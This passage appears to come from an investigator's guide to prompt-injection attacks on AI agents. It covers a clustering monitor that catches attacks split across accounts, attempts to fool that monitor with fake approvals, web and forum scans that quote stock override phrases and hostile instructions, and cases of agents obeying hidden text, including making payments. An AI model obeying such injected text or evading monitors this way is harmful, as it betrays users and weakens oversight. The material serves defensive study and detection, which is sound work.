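| C claims that head office has approved access to all quotes | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.00 | Joins cluster 1 | 0.5 |
| D asks whether a loft conversion needs planning permission | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.41 | 0.96 | Joins cluster 2 | 0.0 |
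| E asks for a copy of E's own quote | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.87 | 0.70 | Joins cluster 1 | 0.1 |
| F claims to be a new manager who needs every quote | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.96 | 0.33 | Joins cluster 1 | 0.6 |

For example, when D's prompt arrives, cluster 1 contains the prompts from A and C, so its centre is (0.98, 0.14). The similarity between D's prompt and this centre is 0.98 × 0.28 + 0.14 × 0.96 = 0.41. The centre of cluster 2 is still B's embedding, (0, 1), which gives a similarity of 0.96. D's prompt therefore joins cluster 2.

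If the standard monitor refuses only requests that score at least 0.8, it would allow all six. The stateful monitor also checks the cluster. In a simple version of its rule, it calls the second model if the two highest scores in a cluster add up to more than 1 and the cluster already held two requests that scored at least 0.3. When C's prompt arrives, the two highest scores add up to 0.9, so the monitor doesn't call the second model. When F's arrives, they add up to 1.1, and the prompts from A and C meet the second condition. The second model therefore receives F's prompt together with those two.

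E is an honest customer whose prompt was placed in the suspicious cluster. With τ at 0.9, the prompt would have formed its own cluster, but a stricter threshold also makes related attacks more likely to be split across clusters. Here the low suspicion score protects E because it keeps the second model from reading the prompt.

The method is fast enough for live use because it compares requests with cluster centres. If a provider has stored a million transcripts in 5,000 clusters, each new request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Brown and colleagues reject repeated clustering of the whole archive, as in Clio, because it would be too slow. An investigator working weeks later would have time to cluster the same archive several times with different embeddings and thresholds.

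### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed the conversations from their attacks with harmless ones, mostly records of coding agents and web chats. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. The larger version would mix 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
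|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better in both settings. When made more sensitive and tested with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 85% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The standard monitor caught as many only when it refused 9% of harmless conversations.

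The stateful monitor also caught attacks roughly 30% earlier. In the slowest cases, attackers took about 25 harmful steps before the stateful monitor stopped them, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. Part of this gain comes from catching more attacks, because the researchers counted a missed attack as lasting until its final step.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. The table can't confirm this, because the two traffic levels have different false-positive rates. A plausible reason is that harmless requests sometimes get moderate suspicion scores by chance. If one in a hundred does, a cluster of 1,000 harmless requests will contain about ten, which may be enough to call the second model.

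A false-positive rate of 1.47% would also mean refusing something in about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the number of harmful ones. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of real traffic.

An attack counted as caught once the monitor refused any one of its requests. This measure doesn't show how many of the attack's other conversations were in the same cluster, which an investigator needs to know. For example, a monitor could score a success by finding only one of an attack's ten accounts.

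### Whether the monitor would find prompt injection

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor mainly on hacking tasks that an attacker had split across accounts. Its usefulness against prompt injection is an inference, and that inference is stronger for direct injection than for indirect injection.

The evidence for direct injection comes from a two-month exercise in which six people attacked successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities, with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same text even after switching accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Direct injection involves the same kind of trial and error as jailbreaking, so a similar result is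 likely.

Some participants also tried to manipulate the monitor, a second model, by inserting fake approvals and classifier results into the transcripts it would read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). This is the closest the study came to testing prompt injection, but the target was the monitor rather than an application in use.

In the exercise, related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to look at several related clusters at once. Ambiguous requests also stayed in clusters too long and caused false alarms. An investigator who finds a suspicious cluster should therefore search the neighbouring ones and check how old its entries are.

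Indirect injection is a harder case because the monitor computes one embedding for the whole conversation, so a hidden sentence would barely register. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines a related problem, in which someone copies a model by sending it large numbers of questions. According to the paper, no monitor that reads only queries can separate such a campaign from ordinary use if its queries have the same statistical distribution as ordinary ones. Victims of indirect injection are ordinary users, so their prompts can easily meet that condition.

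The first step could fail too. If the standard monitor judges the intent behind users' requests, it may detect injections no better than chance, as in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, and the clusters would then accumulate meaningless scores. A version for indirect injection would probably need to score the agent's actions and compute a separate embedding for each retrieved passage, which Brown and colleagues did not test.

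#### A small test that includes injection

Azarafrooz built a benchmark of attacks spread over several sessions. It has one scenario for each of 26 kinds of attack, including gradual prompt injection and the poisoning of an agent's memory, and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios resemble attacks, for example because a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request.

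Azarafrooz tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each scenario in three ways. The model read one session at a time, every message from all the sessions at once, or up to 50 messages that a program had selected as the most informative. The benchmark has two versions. For the second, another model rewrote many of the sessions that looked suspicious on their own, so that more of the evidence lay in how the sessions fitted together.

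| What the model read | Attacks found, first version | Attacks found, second version | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Every message at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading all the sessions at once reduced false alarms but was no better at finding attacks than reading them separately, even though every scenario fitted easily into the model's input. Selecting 50 messages first gave the best results on the second version, which supports Brown and colleagues' choice to show the second model only a few related transcripts. But the numbers are small, all the readers used the same model, and one scenario for each kind of attack is too few to show how well any method finds prompt injection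 specifically.

The program passed on the selected messages in order of rank, not time, so an investigator who uses this method to find suspicious sessions still has to check the full histories to establish what happened first.

Azarafrooz also warns that when many sessions are joined into one text for a model to review, messages that are harmless separately can combine into an injection aimed at that model. An attacker may add a final session claiming that the earlier ones were an authorised security drill. If the model then withdraws its finding, the benchmark counts this as a failure. In a real case, the investigator should check such a claim with the people who would have authorised the drill, because anyone could have typed it.

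### What clustering misses and wrongly groups

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that detectors which judge groups of similar queries cut the success rate of one automated jailbreaking method from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. They also showed that attackers who know about a clustering defence can adapt to it.

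Clustering also needs repetition. If an attacker sends one successful prompt from one account, the investigator has nothing to group it with and has only that session's history and the detector's score.

Conversely, harmless users can form a tight cluster. A company that tests a chatbot from ten accounts may send many similar, unusual prompts, and *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* warns that such a customer can look like an attacker. Staff who follow the same training exercise could produce a similar pattern.

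## What scans of the web and criminal forums have found

Most of the clustering experiments used simulated attacks, so they don't show how often people attempt indirect injection in practice. Scans of the public web provide some evidence, because an attacker who wants AI agents to read a page usually has to put the text where other programs can read it too. But a scan finds only attempts. An attempt becomes a compromise when an agent reads the text and acts on it, and the evidence for that is in the victim's session history.

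### Phrase searches of archived pages

The largest published count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Soheil Khodayari and colleagues. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes copies of billions of web pages, for their 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and discarded tutorials, code examples and articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to 285 hosts (a host is roughly a website) out of 24.8 million.

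The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, which added 3,312 injections and 1,757 hosts to the collection. These searches returned only servers that matched a phrase, so they can't show how common injection is.

The table gives the aims that the researchers inferred for the whole collection of 15,387. One injection can have several aims.

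| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
| Exposing AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Write only a positive review |
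| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal confidential instructions |

Much of this prompt injection is part of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages. In 81% of the Common Crawl cases, the site's operator had added the text. The 13 attempts to steal data and the 157 injections containing destructive commands for a database or computer are the closest to what most people would call an attack.

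Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright. The figure is high partly because many of the phrases they searched for were commands to ignore earlier instructions. Their search would probably have missed an injection written as a polite business request.

Google published results from a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It looked for stock phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether the text fitted the page around it, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to improve a site's search ranking, or attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were crude. Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 archive than in the one from November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500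 to 3,300.

### Headers and files written for AI systems

A web server sends every page with headers that carry details such as the file type. Browsers don't display the headers, but a tool that fetches pages for an AI agent may pass them to the model. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes a search of the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. Andrews did the search for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems. Most of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as llms.txt, a file in which a website describes itself to AI systems. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of them were pranks.

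Khodayari and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with Andrews's, even though they found header injections on more than 1,600 hosts. Most of those hosts came from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan. In Common Crawl alone, they found header injections on at most 179 hosts, after searching more than five times as many pages as Andrews.

Andrews also tested whether three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would obey instructions in headers. The models noticed the headers and ignored them by default, but obeyed them in seven of the nine runs in which the user had asked them to do what the site said. An investigator who finds that an agent obeyed a header should therefore check whether the user had told it to follow the site's instructions.

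Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files. Ten matched the strictest search for injections, and the researchers read all ten. Six were false positives, including two from a blog that explains how language models work. The four real ones were a bug hunter's labelled test and three apparent jokes, one of which told the model to bark like a dog.

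Of the same files, 102 contained promotional instructions, such as always recommending the company's product, and 3,793 contained mild steering, such as guidance on which pages to focus on. A broad definition of prompt injection could therefore yield nearly 3,900 cases, compared with the four Common Crawl reports.

### Malicious sites found by security companies

Security companies look specifically for malicious pages, so their examples are more alarming. In March 2026, Unit 42 published 12 cases from its telemetry, the data its systems collect about web pages. It also described a more elaborate attack that it had first reported in December 2025. A page advertising military glasses, with a fake discount and invented customer comments, contained 24 injections meant to make an AI ad-review system approve the page. The attacker hid them in different ways, such as in zero-size text and in scripts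 that added text after the page loaded.

The 24 approvals hidden in the page are good evidence of a deliberate attack, because an honest advertiser has no reason to hide them. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad checker in use.

In its telemetry, Unit 42 classed 28.6% of the injections as attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% as attempts to destroy data and 9.5% as attempts to get past AI moderators. It does not give the total, so these percentages can't be converted to counts. Unit 42 rates severity by the harm an injection would do if it worked. It therefore rates a hidden command to delete an AI system's database as "critical", however unlikely any system is to obey. Google considered a similar command unlikely to succeed and thought most such pages were experiments or pranks.

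Forcepoint published ten cases in April 2026 and treats them all as attacks, but some may not be. In one, a blog contained hidden instructions for AI systems to credit its author by name and keep inserting the word "cows". Another contained instructions for an AI assistant to hand over a secret key but not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the answer in a hacking contest, so the page may have been a puzzle. Forcepoint suggests that wording shared across several domains is a sign of organised tools, though people also copy one another's text.

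Zscaler has stronger evidence of fraud. In July 2026 it described a site that posed as documentation for Python software and appeared high in search results. The site contained hidden text telling AI agents they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The page offered payment by card or in cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ether), then generated a fake key. Zscaler linked the site through a GitHub account to nine others with different cover stories.

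Zscaler's other case was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the official site. None of 26 models accepted the copy when they also had the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. Zscaler does not report testing the copy with the hidden text removed, so the imitation alone may have fooled the models.

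### Injection tools for sale on closed forums

Attackers can also deliver injections by email, which web scans don't cover. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 article by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools that criminals advertise on closed forums for about $150 a month and up.

| Tool | How it is supposed to work | What Proofpoint shows |
|---|---|---|
| Email generator | An assistant that processes the mailbox obeys white text on a white background | A generated email with a hidden request for files |
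| PDF generator | An agent that scans attachments obeys text inside the file | A confidentiality agreement with an instruction to send out all spreadsheets |
| Calendar invitation generator | An assistant obeys instructions in the agenda when it summarises the meeting | An invitation that entered the recipient's calendar before anyone accepted it |
| Web page generator | An agent that visits a page obeys text in an advertisement loaded there | An advertisement with instructions in the description of an image |

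These samples show that the tools can produce files containing injections, but not that an agent has obeyed one. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the text in one of the PDFs as the seller intended. It had not seen criminals use hidden text in emails and documents regularly or on a large scale. It suspects criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well.

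The samples suggest problems that investigators may face. The scanners on VirusTotal did not flag the PDF. The calendar invitation contained instructions for the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. If an agent followed them, the injected text might be gone from the calendar but could still be in the session history.

### Why the counts differ

The table compares what each source searched and what evidence it has that the injections worked.

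| Source | What it searched | Attempts reported | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion archived pages, plus targeted searches | 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts | Tests on 13 models |
| Google | Several Common Crawl archives | No total | None |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses | 30 sites | Tests on three models, with headers written for the tests |
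| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files | 4 files | None |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | 13 cases described, no total | None |
| Forcepoint | Its own telemetry | 10 sites | None |
| Zscaler | Malicious websites it had observed | 2 campaigns, 11 domains | Tests on 26 models |
| Proofpoint | Closed criminal forums | 4 kinds of tool | None |

Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. One of Forcepoint's ten cases is a site with hidden instructions for AI systems to send the user there and stop. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 instances of a template with the same request, on 359 pages of a single host. If this is the same site, as seems likely, it adds one case to Forcepoint's total and 1,262 to theirs.

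Adding the reports together would also count some sites twice. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list perceptivepumpkin, a site with an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal. A fake running-shoe blog is one of Unit 42's 12 cases, and four months later Zscaler identified it as one of the ten sites linked to the same GitHub account.

Scans of Common Crawl miss most social media because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login. A search of stored page source can miss text that a script assembles after the page loads, such as some of the injections in the military-glasses advertisement.

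Some sites may also show their injections only to AI visitors. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. A site that can identify AI bots can also send them different text. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their scan would miss an injection if the operator showed it only to particular AI agents and sent ordinary crawlers a clean page. Alibaba Cloud's servers similarly added instructions only to responses for the company's own command-line tool.

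An investigator checking such a page should therefore request it both with the identifying string that the agent used and in an ordinary browser. Even if neither version contains an injection, the owner may have changed the page since the agent's visit. When Khodayari and colleagues returned in January 2026 to the pages where they had found injections in HTML elements, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections were gone.

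### What would show that an attempt worked

To test whether the injections in their collection could work, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different ones, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 0.2% when they received the server's full response, including headers. Plain text lacks the markup that would show the model that a passage was hidden. But part of the difference arose because the full responses were often too long for the models, and about a quarter of the full-response runs ended in an error.

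To repeat such a test, an investigator needs to know which format the agent received. An agent that warns about an injection in its reply may still have obeyed it, since in six runs the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test can't show how often an agent would have made a payment or deleted a file.

Zscaler's test came closer to a real theft. Its agent could browse the web and make simulated payments, and had instructions to work independently. Four of the 26 models paid the fake licence fee. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the maximum exposure, so agents that need approval for payments would be safer.

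Zscaler also checked the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet for payments. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier attacks. Even a payment of the requested amount would not prove that an AI agent had sent it, because the page showed the same payment options to human developers.

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, who suspects the attacker chose small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If so, some victims may never notice the loss.

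Zscaler nevertheless writes that its tests show "measurable real-world impact". The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, goes further. Its AI-generated summary states that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, although Zscaler identified no victim. Anyone counting entries in incident databases should therefore check the original report before treating an entry as a compromise.

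A harmless package that contacts its author when it runs can provide better evidence. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who examined 8,265 llms.txt and similar files on the sites of defence contractors and other large companies. They found references to unregistered software packages or domains in 120 of the files. They registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server. A machine ran one within an hour.

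The researchers planted no instructions in the files, so this was not prompt injection, but an attacker could register the same names. The contact proves that code ran on somebody's machine, which a web scan cannot show. An investigator would need an AI agent's session history to show that the agent had installed the package because of the file.

### The indicators these reports published

| Source | Published indicators |
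|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 16 websites or pages, two Stripe payment links and one PayPal link |
| Forcepoint | Ten domains |
| Zscaler | 11 domains, ten GitHub repositories and one cryptocurrency wallet address |
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Its ten most common templates and the names of headers that carried injections |

Proofpoint's article lists no domains or hashes that a company could search for. The other sources' lists mix fraud with jokes. Unit 42's list includes a blog article on accessibility settings whose author had hidden an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A company that blocked every listed address would also block that article, and an alert for it would be weak evidence that the company was under attack.

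The wallet address and payment links are more useful, because an agent has little reason to send money through them unless something has directed it to. A company can search its agents' tool calls for these first, then their browsing records for the domains. If an agent visited the fake Python page, the investigator should check whether the hidden text reached the model and what the agent did next. A payment to the listed wallet a few seconds later would be strong evidence of a compromise, especially if the user had only asked for help with an error. If the complete record shows that the agent closed the page and recommended a different package, the attempt failed.

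## Telling a coordinated campaign from isolated attempts

Suppose the building firm reports the redirected invoice, and three other companies reply that they found nearly the same hidden sentence in their own invoices. One thief may have sent all four, or four strangers could have bought the same tool, copied the same blog post or thought of the same trick. If one thief is responsible, a domain or bank account found at one company may help the other three, but if the senders are unrelated, each company has a separate case.

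Similar text alone does not establish a campaign, because it shows neither a common aim nor cooperation.

### Four explanations for similar attacks

The table lists what an investigator should expect under each explanation. In indirect injection, the accounts to compare are those that delivered the text, such as the senders' email accounts.

| What to compare | One actor or team | Separate users of one tool | Copying from a public post | Independent invention |
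|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Private quirks recur | The tool's stock phrases, or one trick in many wordings | Close to the post, including its mistakes | Similar idea in different words |
| Timing | Sessions follow one another | Each user keeps their own hours | A burst after the post appears | No common start |
| Accounts | A new account starts soon after the last one is blocked | Unrelated | Unrelated | Unrelated |
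| Infrastructure | Shared servers, keys or receiving addresses | The same software on unrelated servers | Unrelated, unless the post supplies an address | Unrelated |
| Order of refinement | Later accounts continue where earlier ones failed | Each user starts the tool's sequence from the beginning | The attack arrives in finished form | Each attacker makes their own early mistakes |
| Final aim | The same victim or beneficiary | Each user's own | Each copier's own, or the post's example left unchanged | Each attacker's own |

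The order in which attempts are refined can be especially informative. Suppose a visitor asks a building firm's chatbot for another customer's quote, and the chatbot replies that it needs a quote number. Ten minutes later, a new account makes the same request and supplies a number. The two accounts may be linked, because a stranger would probably have left out the number at first and been refused too.

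Automated tools can vary the wording of injections enough to hide their common origin. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study of two programs that generate injections to test AI agents. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers think that once such a program finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both programs had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording. Two strangers who run the same program could therefore send prompts that share few words but work the same way.

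Once an idea is in circulation, it is hard to tell whether an attacker copied it or invented it independently. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) covers an attack on a target in Ukraine in which the hacking group UAC-0099 put a comment about nuclear weapons into a malicious script so that an AI system analysing the script would refuse to continue. Attackers had put similar text into Python software packages at least two months earlier, but the shared trick does not show that the two attacks are connected. There is better evidence that the script belongs to UAC-0099, because it installs a program only that group is known to use.

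The Python packages belonged to a series of attacks, and investigators had linked the earlier waves to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The code of the attackers' worm, a program that spreads by itself, was good evidence of who was responsible until somebody leaked it. Anyone could have used the code after that, so attribution has been uncertain for anything after 12 May 2026.

Some methods are so common that they are almost no evidence of who used them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 agent competition, variants of one method, replacing the operator's instructions, succeeded against every model and for every goal. Participants may have learned from one another, so the competition can't show how often people invent the method independently.

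The explanations can also combine. A team may use a public tool, and a lone attacker may start from a blog post and refine it across several accounts.

### How often a busy day happens by chance

Analysts often notice a possible campaign because a pattern suddenly becomes more frequent. Suppose a certain phrase turns up in a company's prompts twice a day on average, and each appearance is independent of the others. The number of appearances in a day then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of nine or more is

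*P*(*X* ≥ 9) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁸ e⁻² 2ᵏ/*k*! ≈ 0.00024.

If the analyst had chosen this phrase in advance, such a day would be striking, because it would happen by chance about once every 11 or 12 years.

But an analyst who tracks 200 such phrases has 200 × 365 = 73,000 chances a year to see a busy day. Investigating every busy day would mean investigating, on average, 73,000 × 0.00024, or about 17, coincidences a year. Raising the threshold from nine appearances to eleven would reduce that to about 0.6.

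The calculation also assumes that the average never changes, which is unrealistic for attack phrases. Suppose the average is eight on one day in ten, because somebody has just shared the phrase on a forum, and 1.33 on the other days. The overall average is still two, but the probability of nine or more appearances in a day is now about 4%, so the analyst should expect roughly 3,000 such bursts a year across the 200 phrases. The people behind a burst could all be strangers, so a burst is a reason to compare the sessions for evidence of coordination, not evidence in itself.

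### What a shared misspelling is worth

Suppose two of the companies compare their invoices and find the same rare misspelling in the hidden sentence. Before they found it, the investigator had put the odds that the attacks were coordinated at 1 to 20, because most pairs of similar attacks in past cases were unrelated.

The investigator then estimates how likely the shared misspelling is under each explanation. If the attacks are coordinated, there might be a 25% chance that both contain it. If they are unrelated, the chance might be 0.5%. The misspelling is then 50 times likelier under coordination, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

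1/20 × 50 = 2.5.

The odds are now 2.5 to 1 in favour of coordination, a probability of about 71%. This would justify pooling the companies' records, but it leaves about a 29% chance that the attacks are unrelated.

Now suppose the misspelling comes from a template on a public website. Strangers who copied the template would share the mistake about as often as partners would, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay near 1 to 20. Investigators should search for the misspelling online and find out when it first appeared. A template published after both invoices arrived can't explain the shared misspelling, although an earlier copy might exist elsewhere.

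A failed search does not settle the matter, because the template may be on a closed forum, and even a small chance of this greatly weakens the misspelling as evidence of coordination. If the investigator puts that chance at 10%, the probability of the shared misspelling in unrelated attacks rises from 0.5% to about 3% (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 25%). The ratio then falls from 50 to about 8.5, and the odds of coordination fall from 2.5:1 to about 0.4:1.

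An investigator can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the two sentences share an odd piece of punctuation as well, the investigator might multiply by 50 again and get odds of 125 to 1. But the misspelling and the punctuation could both come from one template, in which case the punctuation adds almost nothing. A shared receiving account would add more, because a template's author has no reason to supply the thief's bank details. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since one accomplice may launder money for several thieves.

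### An experiment on linking sessions to one attacker

In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured which traces best link sessions. They generated about 2,000 synthetic sessions with several AI agents that shared no memory. About 70% of the sessions were harmless, 15% contained isolated indirect injections, and 15% belonged to campaigns by 24 simulated attackers.

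Their program compares two sessions at a time, whereas the clustering methods described earlier sort texts into groups. It measures how similar the sessions are in their tool calls, including which calls failed and what the agent tried next, and in their wording, using short runs of characters. The combined score is

*K* = 0.6 × (similarity of tool calls) + 0.4 × (similarity of wording).

For example, two sessions with tool similarity 0.9 and wording similarity 0.3 score 0.66. Two sessions that share a template but lead to different actions, with tool similarity 0.2 and wording similarity 0.9, score 0.48. The program also measured timing but gave it no weight, because timing did not help on the calibration data.

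The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a pair of sessions from one campaign scores higher than a pair from different campaigns. In the harder test, each attacker wrote in two styles, and many attackers shared each style. The program had to score a pair of sessions by one attacker in different styles above a pair by different attackers in the same style.

| What the program compared | Main test | Harder test |
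|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Tool calls | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Wording and tool calls | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Timing | 0.56 | – |

When unrelated attackers wrote alike, wording had an AUC of 0.27, which is worse than guessing, and it pointed to the wrong pair 73% of the time. Investigators should expect the same problem when attackers copy a public template. Tool calls were still useful but far from conclusive. The combined score also fell to 0.60 in a separate comparison limited to attacks of the same kind, so part of its success came from distinguishing between different kinds of attack.

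Even 0.82 is too low to identify a campaign automatically. A thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs. If ten of the sessions belong to one campaign, only 45 pairs are real links, and about 90,000 unrelated pairs would score higher than a typical real one. Park and colleagues recommend using the score to decide which sessions an analyst should read together, not to block anyone. They also warn that a record of writing style can capture the habits of harmless users.

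The attackers, the harmless traffic and the timing were all artificial, so the weak result for timing may not hold for real sessions. The researchers think the best next test would use real campaigns whose membership was established from evidence other than writing style, such as an incident investigation or shared infrastructure.

### Microsoft: 31 companies and one kind of button

Microsoft (2026) reported a case in which apparently separate actors used nearly the same wording. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, written to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The links were typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, instructing it to write a summary and to remember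 the company as a trusted source.

A link that prefills an AI assistant's prompt resembles indirect injection because somebody else wrote the text and the user is the victim. But a session history would probably record the text as the user's own prompt, so an investigator needs the link to find out where the text came from. Microsoft suggests searching emails, Teams messages and click records for links to AI assistants that contain prefilled text with words such as "remember" or "authoritative source".

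Each company promoted itself, which suggests that the prompts had separate authors, even though every prompt asked the assistant to remember something or to favour the company in future. Microsoft's researchers found a likely common source for the prompts in free tools for adding such buttons to a website, including a software package called CiteMET. They concluded that all the companies were legitimate businesses.

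The evidence suggests that the companies used the same technique, and many of them probably used the same tool. Microsoft does not say how many of the 50 prompts came from CiteMET. Some companies may have copied a competitor's button, since anyone can read the prompt in the link. Comparing each button's code with the CiteMET package's output could settle this.

Microsoft calls the activity a "campaign" in its table of attack techniques, but 31 companies that each advertise themselves have no common aim. A smaller campaign could still exist among them, for instance if one marketing agency installed the buttons for several clients. The prompts would look the same either way, so an investigator would have to ask the companies who built their websites.

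### GreyNoise: what network fingerprints can separate

In January 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported on honeypots (decoy servers) that posed as Ollama, a program for running language models locally. The honeypots recorded 91,403 attack sessions from October 2025. The attackers were doing reconnaissance and probing for ordinary server flaws, not injecting prompts, but investigators face the same problem of deciding which sessions belong together.

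In one of two campaigns GreyNoise identified, attackers tried to make servers contact an outside address. 99% of the attacks had the same network fingerprint, a short code that summarises how a program composes its web requests. Without that match, the requests might have seemed to come from many separate attackers, because they used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries. GreyNoise inferred that the attackers shared automated tooling, probably the public scanner Nuclei, and that they were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

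Because many people use Nuclei, the fingerprint is strong evidence that requests came from the same software but much weaker evidence that they came from the same operator. A follow-up, Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*, describes a few dozen requests from three IP addresses in March and April 2026. They had the same structure and even the same unusual word in the address they told servers to contact. That word could be the tool's default or an operator's private marker. Zenity Labs considered the requests "plausibly fragments of more than one campaign". It was also more suspicious of the motive than GreyNoise was, partly because other companies had flagged the IP addresses as malicious. However, one of the three is an exit point of the anonymity network Tor, which many unrelated people share.

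The other campaign in GreyNoise's report came from only two addresses, with 80,469 sessions in eleven days from 28 December. The sessions were used to test more than 73 model endpoints with harmless questions, apparently to find servers that would give free access to paid models. The case for a single operator is stronger here, because two computers did the same unusual job over the same period. GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had long records of attacks on other systems. However, the addresses may have changed hands, which makes those records less conclusive.

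The questions would have been a poor guide to whether the attempts were coordinated. One asked how many states there are in the United States. In the same month, *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) reported that question in the logs of another honeypot. It may have come from the same operator or from anyone else using the same script, so comparing source addresses would be a better test than comparing wording.

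Shorter prompts are even weaker evidence of a link between senders. Between February and June 2026, 235 addresses sent about 60,000 requests to honeypots run by Zenity Labs only to check whether a server was working. Many of these requests were as short as "hi", and a shared greeting can't link two senders. The pattern of requests can be more informative. One address sent the greeting to eight models exactly 2,619 times each, which shows that a single automated process worked through the list of models.

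### Anthropic: sessions that depended on one another

In a third case, one operation spread its work over many sessions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully. The operators prompted Claude directly, rather than injecting prompts into a third party's AI system, and persuaded it to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. The records show how separate sessions can reveal a common operation.

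The operators' software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. It tracked progress and combined results from multiple sessions, so an attack could resume days later without anyone explaining it again. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic itself says the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

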